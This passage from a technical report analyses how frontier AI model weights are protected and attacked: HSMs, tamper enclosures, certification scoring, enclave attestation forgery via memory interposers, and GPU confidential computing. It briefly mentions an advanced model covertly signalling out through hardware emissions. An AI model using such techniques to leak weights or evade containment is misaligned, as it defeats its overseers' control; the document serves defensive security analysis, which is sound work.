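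Shielded racks provide some of the protection that masking provides inside a chip. The draft requires them to weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, which reduces the signal's amplitude by a factor of 100,000. If the background noise stayed the same, an attacker outside the rack in the earlier power-analysis example would need 10 billion times as many recordings, and collecting them would take nearly eight million years instead of seven hours. The shield doesn't protect against an antenna inside the rack. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the full 100 decibels are necessary. They also see a use for shielding that has no equivalent in smartcards, which is to block messages that an advanced model might send out by varying its hardware's emissions.

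Screened staff and regular inspections protect the machines from people who are allowed near them. Under the draft, only employees with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected area unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. The company checks their backgrounds again every 13 months. RAND's SL5 measures add armed guards and frequent (for example, weekly) inspections of the equipment for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. These inspections partly substitute for tamper sensors, but a sensor can respond during an attack, while an inspector may not find a drill hole until days later.

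Insiders are the weak point of this arrangement. Guards and shielded walls don't stop a technician with a valid pass, which leaves only the second person in the room and the hardware itself to do so. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can and may need official help. Nevo sees AI hardware as an opportunity to improve protection against physical access, including by authorized insiders.

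The evidence for these measures is also weaker than the evidence for a smartcard, which outsiders have tested. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. Relying on the building instead of the chip can therefore mean relying on security that only the company has certified.

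### When the operator is the adversary

Guards and screened staff can protect weights only if the people they answer to want the weights protected. Thiergart and colleagues design their network for training and internal use, with no connection to the outside, so the developer can control the site. A developer that rents machines from a cloud company, or installs its model at a customer's site, depends on the site operator's guards. An operator that wants the weights can let its own engineers into the room, switch off the alarms and open the racks.

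The operator then has most of the advantages of a card thief in a workshop. It can work without interruption, and a broken accelerator looks like an ordinary hardware fault. Its machines also receive the weights in normal service, an advantage the burglar lacks. The stricter, identification-only score is therefore the right one here. Attestation can show the developer which chip and software are running, but not normally who is standing next to the machine.

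RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly, and it warns that protection is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Such a state could order even an honest operator to cooperate, or it could seize the building. The accelerator would then have to protect the weights by itself, as a bank card protects its key after a theft, but against a much stronger attacker.

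## Hardware security modules and tamper-responding enclosures

Banks and signing services already use hardware security modules (HSMs) to guard keys in computer rooms, so an HSM is an obvious place to keep the key to a file of encrypted weights. The HSM's enclosure is also the basis for proposals to seal entire AI servers against their operators.

### How an HSM keeps its keys

Utimaco's *Security Target Lite for u.trust Anchor* (2022) describes a typical HSM from a German manufacturer, a plug-in server card with its own processor, two gigabytes of memory and a source of random numbers. Hard, opaque epoxy resin and a heat sink cover all the components. The card encrypts every key in its permanent storage. It keeps unencrypted working copies in a few megabytes of its main memory and erases them if its sensors detect abnormal physical conditions.

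Many HSMs also have a conductive mesh, a sheet of fine tracks wrapped around the circuit board. A monitoring circuit passes a current through the tracks. If a drill cuts one track or presses two together, the electrical resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys. The circuit has a battery, so it keeps working when the HSM is unplugged. Other sensors respond to light, an opened cover, or an unusual temperature or voltage. Cold is a particular concern because cold memory chips keep their contents longer without power.

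Attackers have ways around each of these defences. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) describes sliding a needle between two tracks of the mesh, or soldering across its connector so that the circuit still measures an unbroken loop. An attacker can cover a light sensor with black epoxy. Solvents remove the resin but may destroy a mesh wire made of similar material, which sets off the alarm. The document also includes a precisely aimed explosive charge that disables the erasure circuit before it can act.

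An attacker may also try to obtain a key through the HSM's commands. No single command should output a protected key unencrypted, but a combination of commands can. Suppose one key is allowed both to encrypt other keys for export and to decrypt ordinary data. The attacker exports the target key encrypted under the first key, then submits the result as data to decrypt, and the HSM returns the target key unencrypted. Administrators prevent this by allowing each key only one of the two uses.

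HSMs also separate the people who run the device from those who use its keys. Utimaco's card holds up to 31 virtual HSMs for different customers. A global administrator can create, back up and delete them but has no command to read their unencrypted data. Owners commonly require two people to approve a sensitive operation, so that one bribed employee cannot carry it out alone. The security of these roles depends on the security of their logins. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) warns that a hidden microphone near a keypad can reveal a PIN from the sound of the keys.

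### Releasing the key to the weights

A terabyte of weights is 500 times the size of the memory on Utimaco's card, so the HSM would handle only a short key. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and stores the encrypted file on ordinary disks.
2. The HSM encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a wrapping key that stays inside the HSM. The developer stores the wrapped data key beside the weights.
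3. When a server needs to start the model, it sends the wrapped data key to the HSM.
4. The HSM checks the developer's conditions. For example, it may require approval from two employees, limit the number of releases per day, or accept only a server that has passed attestation.
5. If the conditions hold, the HSM unwraps the data key, encrypts it again for that one server and sends it out.
6. The server recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.

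CEN-CENELEC notes that companies already protect databases this way. A developer who discovered that someone had copied the encrypted weights could re-encrypt its own copy and destroy the old wrapping key. The stolen file would then stay unreadable unless someone had also copied the data key.

The HSM's protection ends at step 5, when it releases the data key to the machine that runs the model. An intruder who controls an approved server receives the key in the normal way, and the HSM records an ordinary request. Limiting the number of releases does not help much, because the intruder needs only one. The developer could encrypt each accelerator's share of the weights with a different data key, so that one stolen key exposed only one share, but whoever controlled the server that starts the model would still get all the keys.

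RAND's conditions for SL4 avoid this gap by requiring the enclave that runs the model to create the key and never release it. That rules out a separate HSM for models in use, but an HSM could still protect backups and idle models.

Erasure also creates a risk for the owner. If a faulty sensor triggers it and the HSM held the only copy of the wrapping key, the encrypted weights are lost. Developers therefore need a second HSM or a protected backup of the key, which gives a thief another target.

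### FIPS 140-3 and government-grade equipment

FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The physical requirements for a device with several chips are, in outline:

| Level | Main physical requirements | If someone drills through the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components and case | No protection required |
| 2 | Opaque case, with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | The damage should be visible afterwards |
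| 3 | Strong case or hard resin, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover; protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage | The drilling should seriously damage the device, but the device need not detect it |
| 4 | Tamper-detecting envelope on every side; protection against abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and deliberate faults | The device must detect the drilling and erase its keys |

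The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most against an attacker who has time alone with the device, because a Level 3 device can rely on hard resin that such an attacker may be able to mill away. A FIPS laboratory checks a device against fixed requirements and does not have to search for the easiest attack and score it, as a Common Criteria laboratory does at AVA_VAN.5.

Thiergart and colleagues require Level 3 for network encryptors, but they list as an open question whether it is enough against the most capable states. The alternative is equipment with Type 1 certification from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which they call a higher standard. The government uses this equipment for classified information, and only the government and its contractors have access to it, so an AI company would need official cooperation.

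The draft sets no level for an HSM that holds the key to the weights. Level 3 looks weak for an HSM in a hostile operator's possession, since it does not require the device to detect drilling. Level 3 is easier to justify for an HSM in a room where guards respond within minutes.

The draft also requires two encryptors from different suppliers in series at each connection, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. A developer could similarly wrap the data key twice, using HSMs from two manufacturers. A flaw such as EUCLEAK, which affected Yubico's small HSM, would then remove only one layer, provided the second device did not use the same faulty library.

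### The European profile and the security-box score

The main Common Criteria route for HSMs is the European protection profile EN 419221-5, written for providers of electronic signatures and similar services. The profile requires EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5, and the European Commission lists it among the profiles certified at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5. Utimaco's security target also includes AVA_VAN.5, although the company adapted the profile and does not claim strict conformance. HSMs can therefore reach the same nominal level as smartcard chips.

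Products certified at the same level can differ in their resistance to physical attack. ENISA's *Hardware assessment in EN 419221-5 (HSM PP)* (2025) explains that the profile bases its physical requirements on ISO/IEC 19790, the standard behind FIPS 140-3, so the two routes have overlapping requirements for the enclosure. Signing services also keep their HSMs under strict physical security, so a buyer has to check how far a certificate depends on the security of the room.

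Evaluators also score attacks on HSMs with a different table. ENISA's guide to "hardware devices with security boxes" covers HSMs, payment terminals and tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours. Like the smartcard guide, it adds the points for devising an attack to those for repeating it, but it weights the effort differently:

| | Smartcard table | Security-box table |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for high attack potential | 31 | 35 |
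| Expert attacker | 5 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
| Longest practical time | Over four months: 6 + 10 | Over one month: 5 + 7 |
| Most closely guarded information | Critical+: 9 for identification | Sensitive: 3 + 4 |
| Samples | Points depend on the number of chips | Points depend on the number of devices and on how complete they are |
| High-end focused ion beam | Bespoke equipment | Specialised equipment |
| Limited access to the device | No points | Up to 4 + 5 |

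The security-box guide counts time in eight-hour working days and divides unattended time by three. The 24 hours of analysis in the EUCLEAK attack would therefore count as eight hours if a computer ran it unattended.

Suppose that an expert buys four HSMs, learns over several months how to mill through the resin and bridge the mesh, and then reads the keys from the memory connections. A second expert repeats the attack on an HSM in a data centre, which takes several hours in the server room. The scores for this invented attack might be:

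| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month: 5 | Up to one day: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 2 | Expert: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Four with test keys: 4 | One in full working order: 4 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Less than a day: 3 |
| **Phase total** | **18** | **18** |

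The total is 36, so the HSM could still pass AVA_VAN.5 despite this attack. The smartcard table would give the same effort 30 points, one too few for that level. Most of the difference comes from the eight points for obtaining HSMs and the three for limited access to the server room. The points for limited access make sense for a burglar, but a data-centre operator can work on the HSM for as long as it likes. Without those three points, the total is 33 and the HSM fails. A developer that rents space for its HSM should therefore ask whether the rating relied on limited access.

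Keeping the design secret can also determine whether an HSM passes. A participant in a January 2026 webinar objected, in questions published by CEN-CENELEC, that the scoring gives closed-source products "free brownie points". If the manufacturer in the example published its design, the attack would lose two points for restricted knowledge and score 34. The HSM would then fail, even though its enclosure would be just as hard to open.

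### Putting the accelerators inside

An HSM cannot protect weights after it releases their key, so some researchers propose putting the accelerators inside a tamper-responding enclosure too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that holds an AI chip, all its memory and a "guarantee processor", an extra chip that can enforce rules on what the AI chip does. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, covers both building changes into new accelerators and retrofitting existing ones.

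If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the private attestation key, so the owner would not send the accelerator any more weights. The enclosure could also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

The designers must choose how much to enclose. An enclosure around one accelerator is small, but the weights and intermediate results passing between accelerators then need encryption. A sealed rack protects the links inside it but has far more surface to monitor. A rack 2.2 metres high, 1.2 metres deep and 0.6 metres wide has more than nine square metres of surface, roughly 200 times that of an HSM card. A single needle-sized gap may be enough for an attack. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the systems that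 hold weights need isolation at the level of the rack, the room or the building. The shielded racks in their draft block emissions but are not required to detect drilling or erase anything.

Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, lists sealed AI servers among possible ways to enforce international agreements on AI, but notes that major technical challenges remain in making them tamper-proof. Several of these challenges arise because a machine that runs a large model differs from an HSM.

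### Heat, cables, repairs and false alarms

An HSM card produces little heat, so a manufacturer can cover it in resin and attach a heat sink. One H100 accelerator can draw 700 watts, and a modern rack of 72 accelerators draws about 120 kilowatts. Removing that much heat takes nearly three litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. If the water flows at two metres per second, the rack needs an inlet and an outlet each about four centimetres wide.

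Attackers can put tools through openings of that size. The Joint Interpretation Library describes the same weakness in tachographs, where a thin camera can enter through the printer's paper drawer. A designer could keep the cooling water in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass the heat through a solid metal wall to a second loop outside. The wall would add cost and make cooling less efficient, but no pipe would cross the enclosure.

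Cables need openings as well. Utimaco's card communicates through one server connector and a serial port for logs, whereas AI servers need power and many fast network links. Each cable has to cross the mesh without leaving a gap, and any data it carries must be encrypted before leaving the enclosure. Power cables can also carry a side-channel signal, so they need filters.

Repairs are harder to reconcile with a sealed case. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, a rack of 72 would lose three or four. Opening the rack for each repair would erase its keys and stop the other accelerators. The owner could send another encrypted copy of the weights, but would have to inspect the rack before trusting it with new keys, because a technician could have installed a probe during the repair. Smaller enclosures make repairs easier, since staff can replace a sealed server and send the faulty one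 to a secure workshop. Operators could also leave failed accelerators in place and install spares from the start.

False alarms that are tolerable for a few HSMs could be a serious problem for a large AI company. A developer with 100,000 accelerators in enclosures of eight would have 12,500 enclosures. If each had one false alarm every ten years, three or four would shut down every day. With the optional fuses, one false alarm in a rack of 72 accelerators would destroy about $2.2 million of hardware, at $30,000 per accelerator. A saboteur in the room could also easily destroy hardware by triggering the fuses, though nobody could trigger them remotely.

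Less sensitive alarms would reduce these losses but let attackers do more without being detected. The temperature and power use of an accelerator change sharply as its workload changes, so its sensors have to tolerate conditions that would trigger an alarm in an HSM. The enclosure also needs a battery, because the sensors must work during transport and power cuts. When the battery runs down, the enclosure has to erase its keys or stop detecting tampering.

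### What a laboratory would have to test

The laboratory would have to attack the mesh, sensors and battery as it does for an HSM, and then every pipe, cable and joint. It would also have to repeat these attacks with the accelerators at full load, idle and powered off, because the sensors behave differently in each case.

Erasure needs a separate test. An HSM has a few megabytes to clear, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Overwriting that memory takes about 25 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, and the chip must still have power and work properly. A faster method is to encrypt the memory with a key inside the chip and erase only that key. The laboratory would then have to confirm that no readable weights remained in the computing cores, and that an attacker could not stop the erasure by cutting power, cooling the memory or damaging the circuit.

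Four racks of 72 accelerators, the same number of samples as in the invented HSM attack, would cost more than $8 million for the accelerators alone. Testing could start more cheaply because ENISA's guide allows for non-functional samples that have working tamper detection but lack the final firmware. A manufacturer could supply enclosures with heaters in place of the accelerators, and the laboratory could destroy several of these before it attacked a complete server.

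The staff would also need new skills. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements*, which sets out what evaluation laboratories must be able to do, expects evaluators to read a microcontroller's source code and understand its instruction set and memory layout. For an AI server, they would need similar knowledge of the accelerators, network chips and cooling controls, which run far more code.

The depth of laboratory testing may depend on the product's category. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard for security boxes has three levels of assessment: a review of documents, testing for a fixed time, and testing based on attack potential. The draft counts damage of more than €1 million as high impact. Training a frontier model costs far more than that, so weights would justify the third level. A sealed AI server seems to fit the draft's general description of a security box, but if a product's main use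 belongs to another category, the rules for that category take priority, and they may not require the laboratory to attack the enclosure.

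## Processor enclaves and remote attestation

Sealed AI servers are still proposals, but the large cloud companies already rent out machines with processor enclaves. The enclaves' protection depends on attestation, and in 2025 researchers forged attestation reports using less than $1,000 of equipment.

The three most relevant products are Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system on a shared server). The operator manages virtual machines through software called the hypervisor, which should not be able to read a protected machine's memory.

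### Loading the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for such a service in June 2025. It starts with a loader, a program that can fetch and run a model but contains no secrets. The owner of the weights and the cloud company each read the loader's source code and compile it separately. If the results are identical, both know that the compiled program matches the code they read. The program's measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the program changes, becomes the expected value. The owner encrypts the weights, puts them in ordinary cloud storage and leaves the key with a key service, which may keep it in an HSM.

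Loading the weights then takes five steps:

1. The server starts. Each stage of the start-up measures the next before handing over control, and the hardware records the measurements. This is called measured boot.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, inside the enclave. The hardware puts the public key and the measurements in a report and signs it with an attestation key.
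3. The key service checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with the processor's maker. It also compares the measurements with the expected values.
4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
5. The loader recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside the enclave. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to main memory.

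The owner has to trust something different at each step:

| Step | What the owner trusts | What happens if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Measured boot | The maker's hardware and the start-up firmware | Hostile code runs while the measurements look normal |
| Signed report | The secrecy of the attestation key | An unprotected machine can pose as a protected one |
| Check | The maker's certificates and the owner's list of expected values | The key service accepts a fake or outdated enclave |
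| Key release | The key service and the people who can change its rules | An attacker gets the key without forging anything |
| Decryption | The maker's isolation and memory encryption, and the loader's code | An attacker reads the weights or their key |

Measured boot protects the owner only against changes to the parts it measures. For example, the host gives each virtual machine tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs with access to all of the virtual machine's memory. If nothing measures the tables, a hostile operator can insert code without changing the attestation report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced this attack on SEV-SNP. The post also speculates that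 Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell, in which case a government could order them to hand over the keys.

An out-of-date list of expected values is dangerous even when every report is genuine. Suppose version 1 of the loader has a flaw, and the developer replaces it with version 2 but forgets to remove version 1 from the list. An attacker can then start version 1, which passes every check and receives the key, and exploit the flaw to read the weights.

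Attackers can also target the key service. If it runs in the developer's cloud account, someone who steals an administrator's login can change the release rules and request the key directly. A developer that runs its own key service avoids this, but has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. A third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, which RAND's condition on keys at SL4 effectively requires, but this is difficult because some enclaves have no permanent storage. For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model has to start.

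SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Sardar at TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine while the customer believed it had reached the genuine server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the weights' key is safer because only the holder of the enclave's private key can decrypt it, but this helps only if the report is genuine.

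### Why repeated values reveal a secret

Main memory sits on separate modules plugged into the server. Someone who taps the connection to them sees only the encrypted form of the enclave's data, called ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server enclaves use deterministic encryption, in which the result depends only on the key, the data and the memory address. The same value written twice to the same address therefore produces the same ciphertext. The example below uses invented ciphertexts:

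| Write to one address | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 7F3A | 7F3A |
| Second | No | C210 | 91DE |
| Third | Yes | 7F3A | 04B8 |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can see that the first and third values are the same. If the observer knows what the program wrote the first time, the third value is no longer secret.

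This is enough to recover a private signing key. Signing software often processes each signature's secret nonce a few bits at a time, fetching one value from a small table for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 values and a 256-bit nonce takes 64 fetches. An observer who has worked out which ciphertext stands for which value can read four bits of the nonce from each fetch. As in the EUCLEAK attack, the nonce of one signature is enough to calculate the private key. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the observer recognises values instead of measuring how long the calculation takes.

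Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write. To do this, the processor has to store and protect a counter for each block of memory. An eight-byte counter for every 64-byte block, for example, would take up 125 gigabytes per terabyte of data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. A large AI model needs the larger capacity, so its owner can't simply go back to the older design.

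### The attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its socket. WireTap and TEE.fail record encrypted traffic and look for repeated values. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first, then silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

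| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker obtains | Access to SGX-protected memory, including attestation keys | A key that signs SGX reports | The key behind SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP |

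KU Leuven reported the price of Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Intel (2025) confirms that both Battering RAM and WireTap can expose attestation keys. According to the Ritual employee's post, WireTap takes less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail takes about 15.

All three attacks require physical access to the server. Chuang and colleagues also needed control of its operating system to route the enclave's data through the part of memory they could watch. An intruder would have to obtain both, but the server's operator already has them. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and concluded that hobbyists could do the same.

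### What one stolen key makes possible

SGX and TDX reports depend on a key that Intel certifies for each processor. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a processor that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", the highest status, so the latest updates would not have protected it. They could then sign a report for any software on any machine, even one without an enclave. According to the Ritual employee's post, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest status.

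A thief can therefore get the key to model weights without attacking the server that holds them. The thief can buy a similar server, extract its attestation key at home, and send the key service a forged report with the expected measurements. The key service then encrypts the weights' decryption key for a program the thief controls. The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, which a cloud operator already stores.

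WireTap demonstrated much the same sequence on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its data confidential. The attack used a forged report to join the test network, which then sent back the secret seed that its members share. Model weights have the same weakness, since sending them to one false enclave is enough to lose them.

An owner can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from specific processors it knows are in a secure building. A key that a thief extracts from a server at home is then useless, so the thief has to reach a listed server. Guards help at that point, but the SL5 draft allows them up to 15 minutes to respond in some cases, about as long as the TEE.fail attack takes. The thief would usually have to shut the server down to fit the device, which should at least raise an alarm.

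A model owner who rents machines depends on the cloud company to confirm where a processor is. According to the Ritual employee's post, Microsoft's cloud adds a signed statement of the processor's location, while a TDX report from Google's ordinary protected virtual machines does not show that the machine belongs to Google. Intel has published a standard way for any operator to sign such statements about its processors, but the software to use it was not ready when the post appeared. A signed statement keeps out a thief with a server at home, but it doesn't help an owner who distrusts the operator, because the operator signs it.

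### TEE.fail on the smartcard scale

ENISA did not design the smartcard table for server processors, so the following scores are only illustrative. The plain reading follows Chuang and colleagues' account and assumes the attack took over a month to develop. The generous reading favours the processor wherever there is doubt.

| Factor | Plain: identification | Plain: exploitation | Generous: identification | Generous: exploitation |
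|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month: 5 | Under one day: 3 | Over one month: 5 | Under one week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Multiple expert: 7 | Multiple expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
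| Open samples | Not required: 0 | Not applicable | Not required: 0 | Not applicable |
| **Phase total** | **11** | **7** | **15** | **14** |
| **Attack total** | | **18** | | **29** |

Both totals are below the 31 points needed for AVA_VAN.5. At 18 points, the processor could pass only AVA_VAN.2. At 29 points, it could pass AVA_VAN.4, and a development time of more than four months would raise that total only to 30.

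The plain reading may even give too high a total. It allows up to a day for repeating the attack, to cover fitting the device and preparing the server. If only the reported 15 minutes count, the time adds no points and the total falls to 15, too low for any rating. If the equipment had cost $170,000, as earlier estimated, it would have counted as specialised, and the total under the plain reading would have been 22.

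These totals fit an attacker who breaks in. If the attacker is the operator, only the identification points should count. The score is then 11 on the plain reading and 15 on the generous one, and neither is high enough for a rating.

### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that drops writes to memory. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. The attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. On TDX, the researchers switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. This interposer is a small board that runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

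DDRop also shows that hiding repeated values would not be enough. The processor needs a way to check that the data it reads is the data it last wrote, such as a protected counter for each block.

Other recent attacks on AMD processors use only software, so an operator, or an intruder who has taken over the host, could carry them out remotely:

- *Mior* (2026) diverts the security processor's reads and writes while it sets up SEV-SNP's protections. The protections stay off, although the start-up checks pass. A hostile hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.
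- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the extraction of the secret seed behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processor. AMD derives a different key from this seed for each firmware version, so someone who has the seed can make an outdated machine look updated.
- *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

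Hardware that would stop the physical attacks does not seem close. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will focus on TDX, but TEE.fail and DDRop both affect TDX. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is adding physical protection to some of its chips, but this appears to apply to its Versal line of reprogrammable chips, not the server processors that offer SEV-SNP.

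### The makers' threat model

Neither Intel nor AMD disputes the 2025 results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel adds that its memory encryption provides only limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and does not protect against altered or replayed data. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but does not present it as a defence against TEE.fail.

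The makers' position is reasonable for a developer that runs its own guarded data centre, where the more likely threat is an intruder who takes over the operating system remotely. An enclave is meant to stop that. But many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", and he is right for a developer that rents machines from an operator it distrusts. These products also fail RAND's first condition for an enclave at SL4, which is resistance to physical attack.

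Makers could still obtain a Common Criteria certificate without changing the hardware. The security target could include the assumption that the operator keeps attackers away from the server, just as the target for Infineon's chip relies on the card's software developers to handle keys properly. The laboratory would then test attacks by a hostile hypervisor or another customer's virtual machine, but would not have to score an interposer. An enclave could in principle reach AVA_VAN.5 this way, and TEE.fail would not contradict the certificate.

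Such a certificate would be useful because an owner would know that an independent laboratory had looked for flaws like those behind Mior and SKYFALL and found none that an attacker of the stated strength could exploit in that version. But it would not cover an operator who opens the case. On a smartcard, AVA_VAN.5 covers an attacker with the chip on a workbench, so a buyer who compared the two products by level alone would badly overestimate the enclave's security. The buyer has to read the assumptions before comparing levels. If they exclude physical attacks, the owner needs another safeguard against those attacks, such as guards or a tamper-responding enclosure.

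### Existing evaluations

GlobalPlatform publishes a Common Criteria protection profile for trusted execution environments, intended mainly for phones and similar devices. It also runs PSA Certified, a scheme for the security components in chips for connected devices. Its laboratories work for a fixed time and use a version of the smartcard points table. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) sets the range of attacks that a product must resist at each level:

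| PSA Certified level | Attacks the product must resist | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Up to 15 points | Only if the attacker does not have to repeat them on each device |
| Level 3 | Up to 20 points | Included |
| Level 4 | Up to 24 points | Included |

The scheme assumes that the attacker already runs hostile code in the unprotected part of the chip, and gives no points for achieving this. This assumption suits enclaves, because an enclave's owner has to assume the same about the operating system. Even Level 4, however, is well below the 31 points for AVA_VAN.5.

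GlobalPlatform's examples include an attack very similar to TEE.fail, in which someone probes a device's external memory to recover a key. It scores 21 points, so a Level 4 product must resist it but a Level 3 product need not. The score assumes specialised equipment. If evaluators classed equipment costing less than $1,000 as standard, the attack would score 17 and Level 3 products would have to resist it too.

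Cloud companies have also taken part in reviews of server enclaves outside any certification scheme. Google reviewed the first version of TDX with Intel, and Microsoft and Intel reviewed version 1.5. Both reviews found vulnerabilities, including some in the firmware that enforces the isolation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to a similar 2023 review by the security company NCC Group of Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed to keep Amazon's own staff out of customers' machines.

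In one respect these reviews are more useful to an outsider than a smartcard certificate, because the reviewers published what they found. But the reviews have no pass mark, and no certification body checks whether the reviewers were thorough enough. The maker and its large customers also choose what to examine. Google and Microsoft have good reason to find flaws in hardware they depend on, but they are also the operators a developer may want protection from.

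## Confidential-computing GPUs

Once the weights leave the processor's enclave, the accelerator has to protect them. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, were the first commercial GPUs designed to do this.

### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

NVIDIA fuses a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. The key is part of what *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls the on-die root of trust, on which every later check depends. At startup, secure boot lets the GPU run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Some of this protection predates Hopper. NVIDIA has authenticated its GPU firmware since the Volta generation and added firmware encryption and countermeasures against fault attacks with Turing and Ampere.

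The GPU then reserves most of its memory, for example 90 per cent, as a protected region, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). A firewall stops the host computer from reading this region. Copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move data in bulk, decrypt data entering the region and encrypt data leaving it. Once a computing core has used the protected region, the hardware blocks that core from ordinary memory, so a program cannot simply write unencrypted weights where the host could read them.

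The encryption between processor and GPU avoids the weakness behind TEE.fail. It changes with every message, so repeated data does not produce repeated ciphertext. Both ends also count the messages, so the receiver rejects any old message that an attacker resends.

Later generations mainly extend the encryption to more connections:

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
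| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted across the rack |
| GPUs in one protected system | One, or all eight in certain servers | Up to eight | 72 |

Hopper's unencrypted links are a security gap, even if no weights cross them. A matrix multiplication is linear, so someone who sees enough of its inputs and outputs can calculate the weights. Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by a secret weight. If inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, and inputs of 2 and 1 give 7, the weights must be 2 and 3. Recovering a row of 8,192 weights takes 8,192 independent inputs, which a long document could supply at one per token. GPUs usually exchange results only after several steps, some of them nonlinear, so a real attack would be harder.

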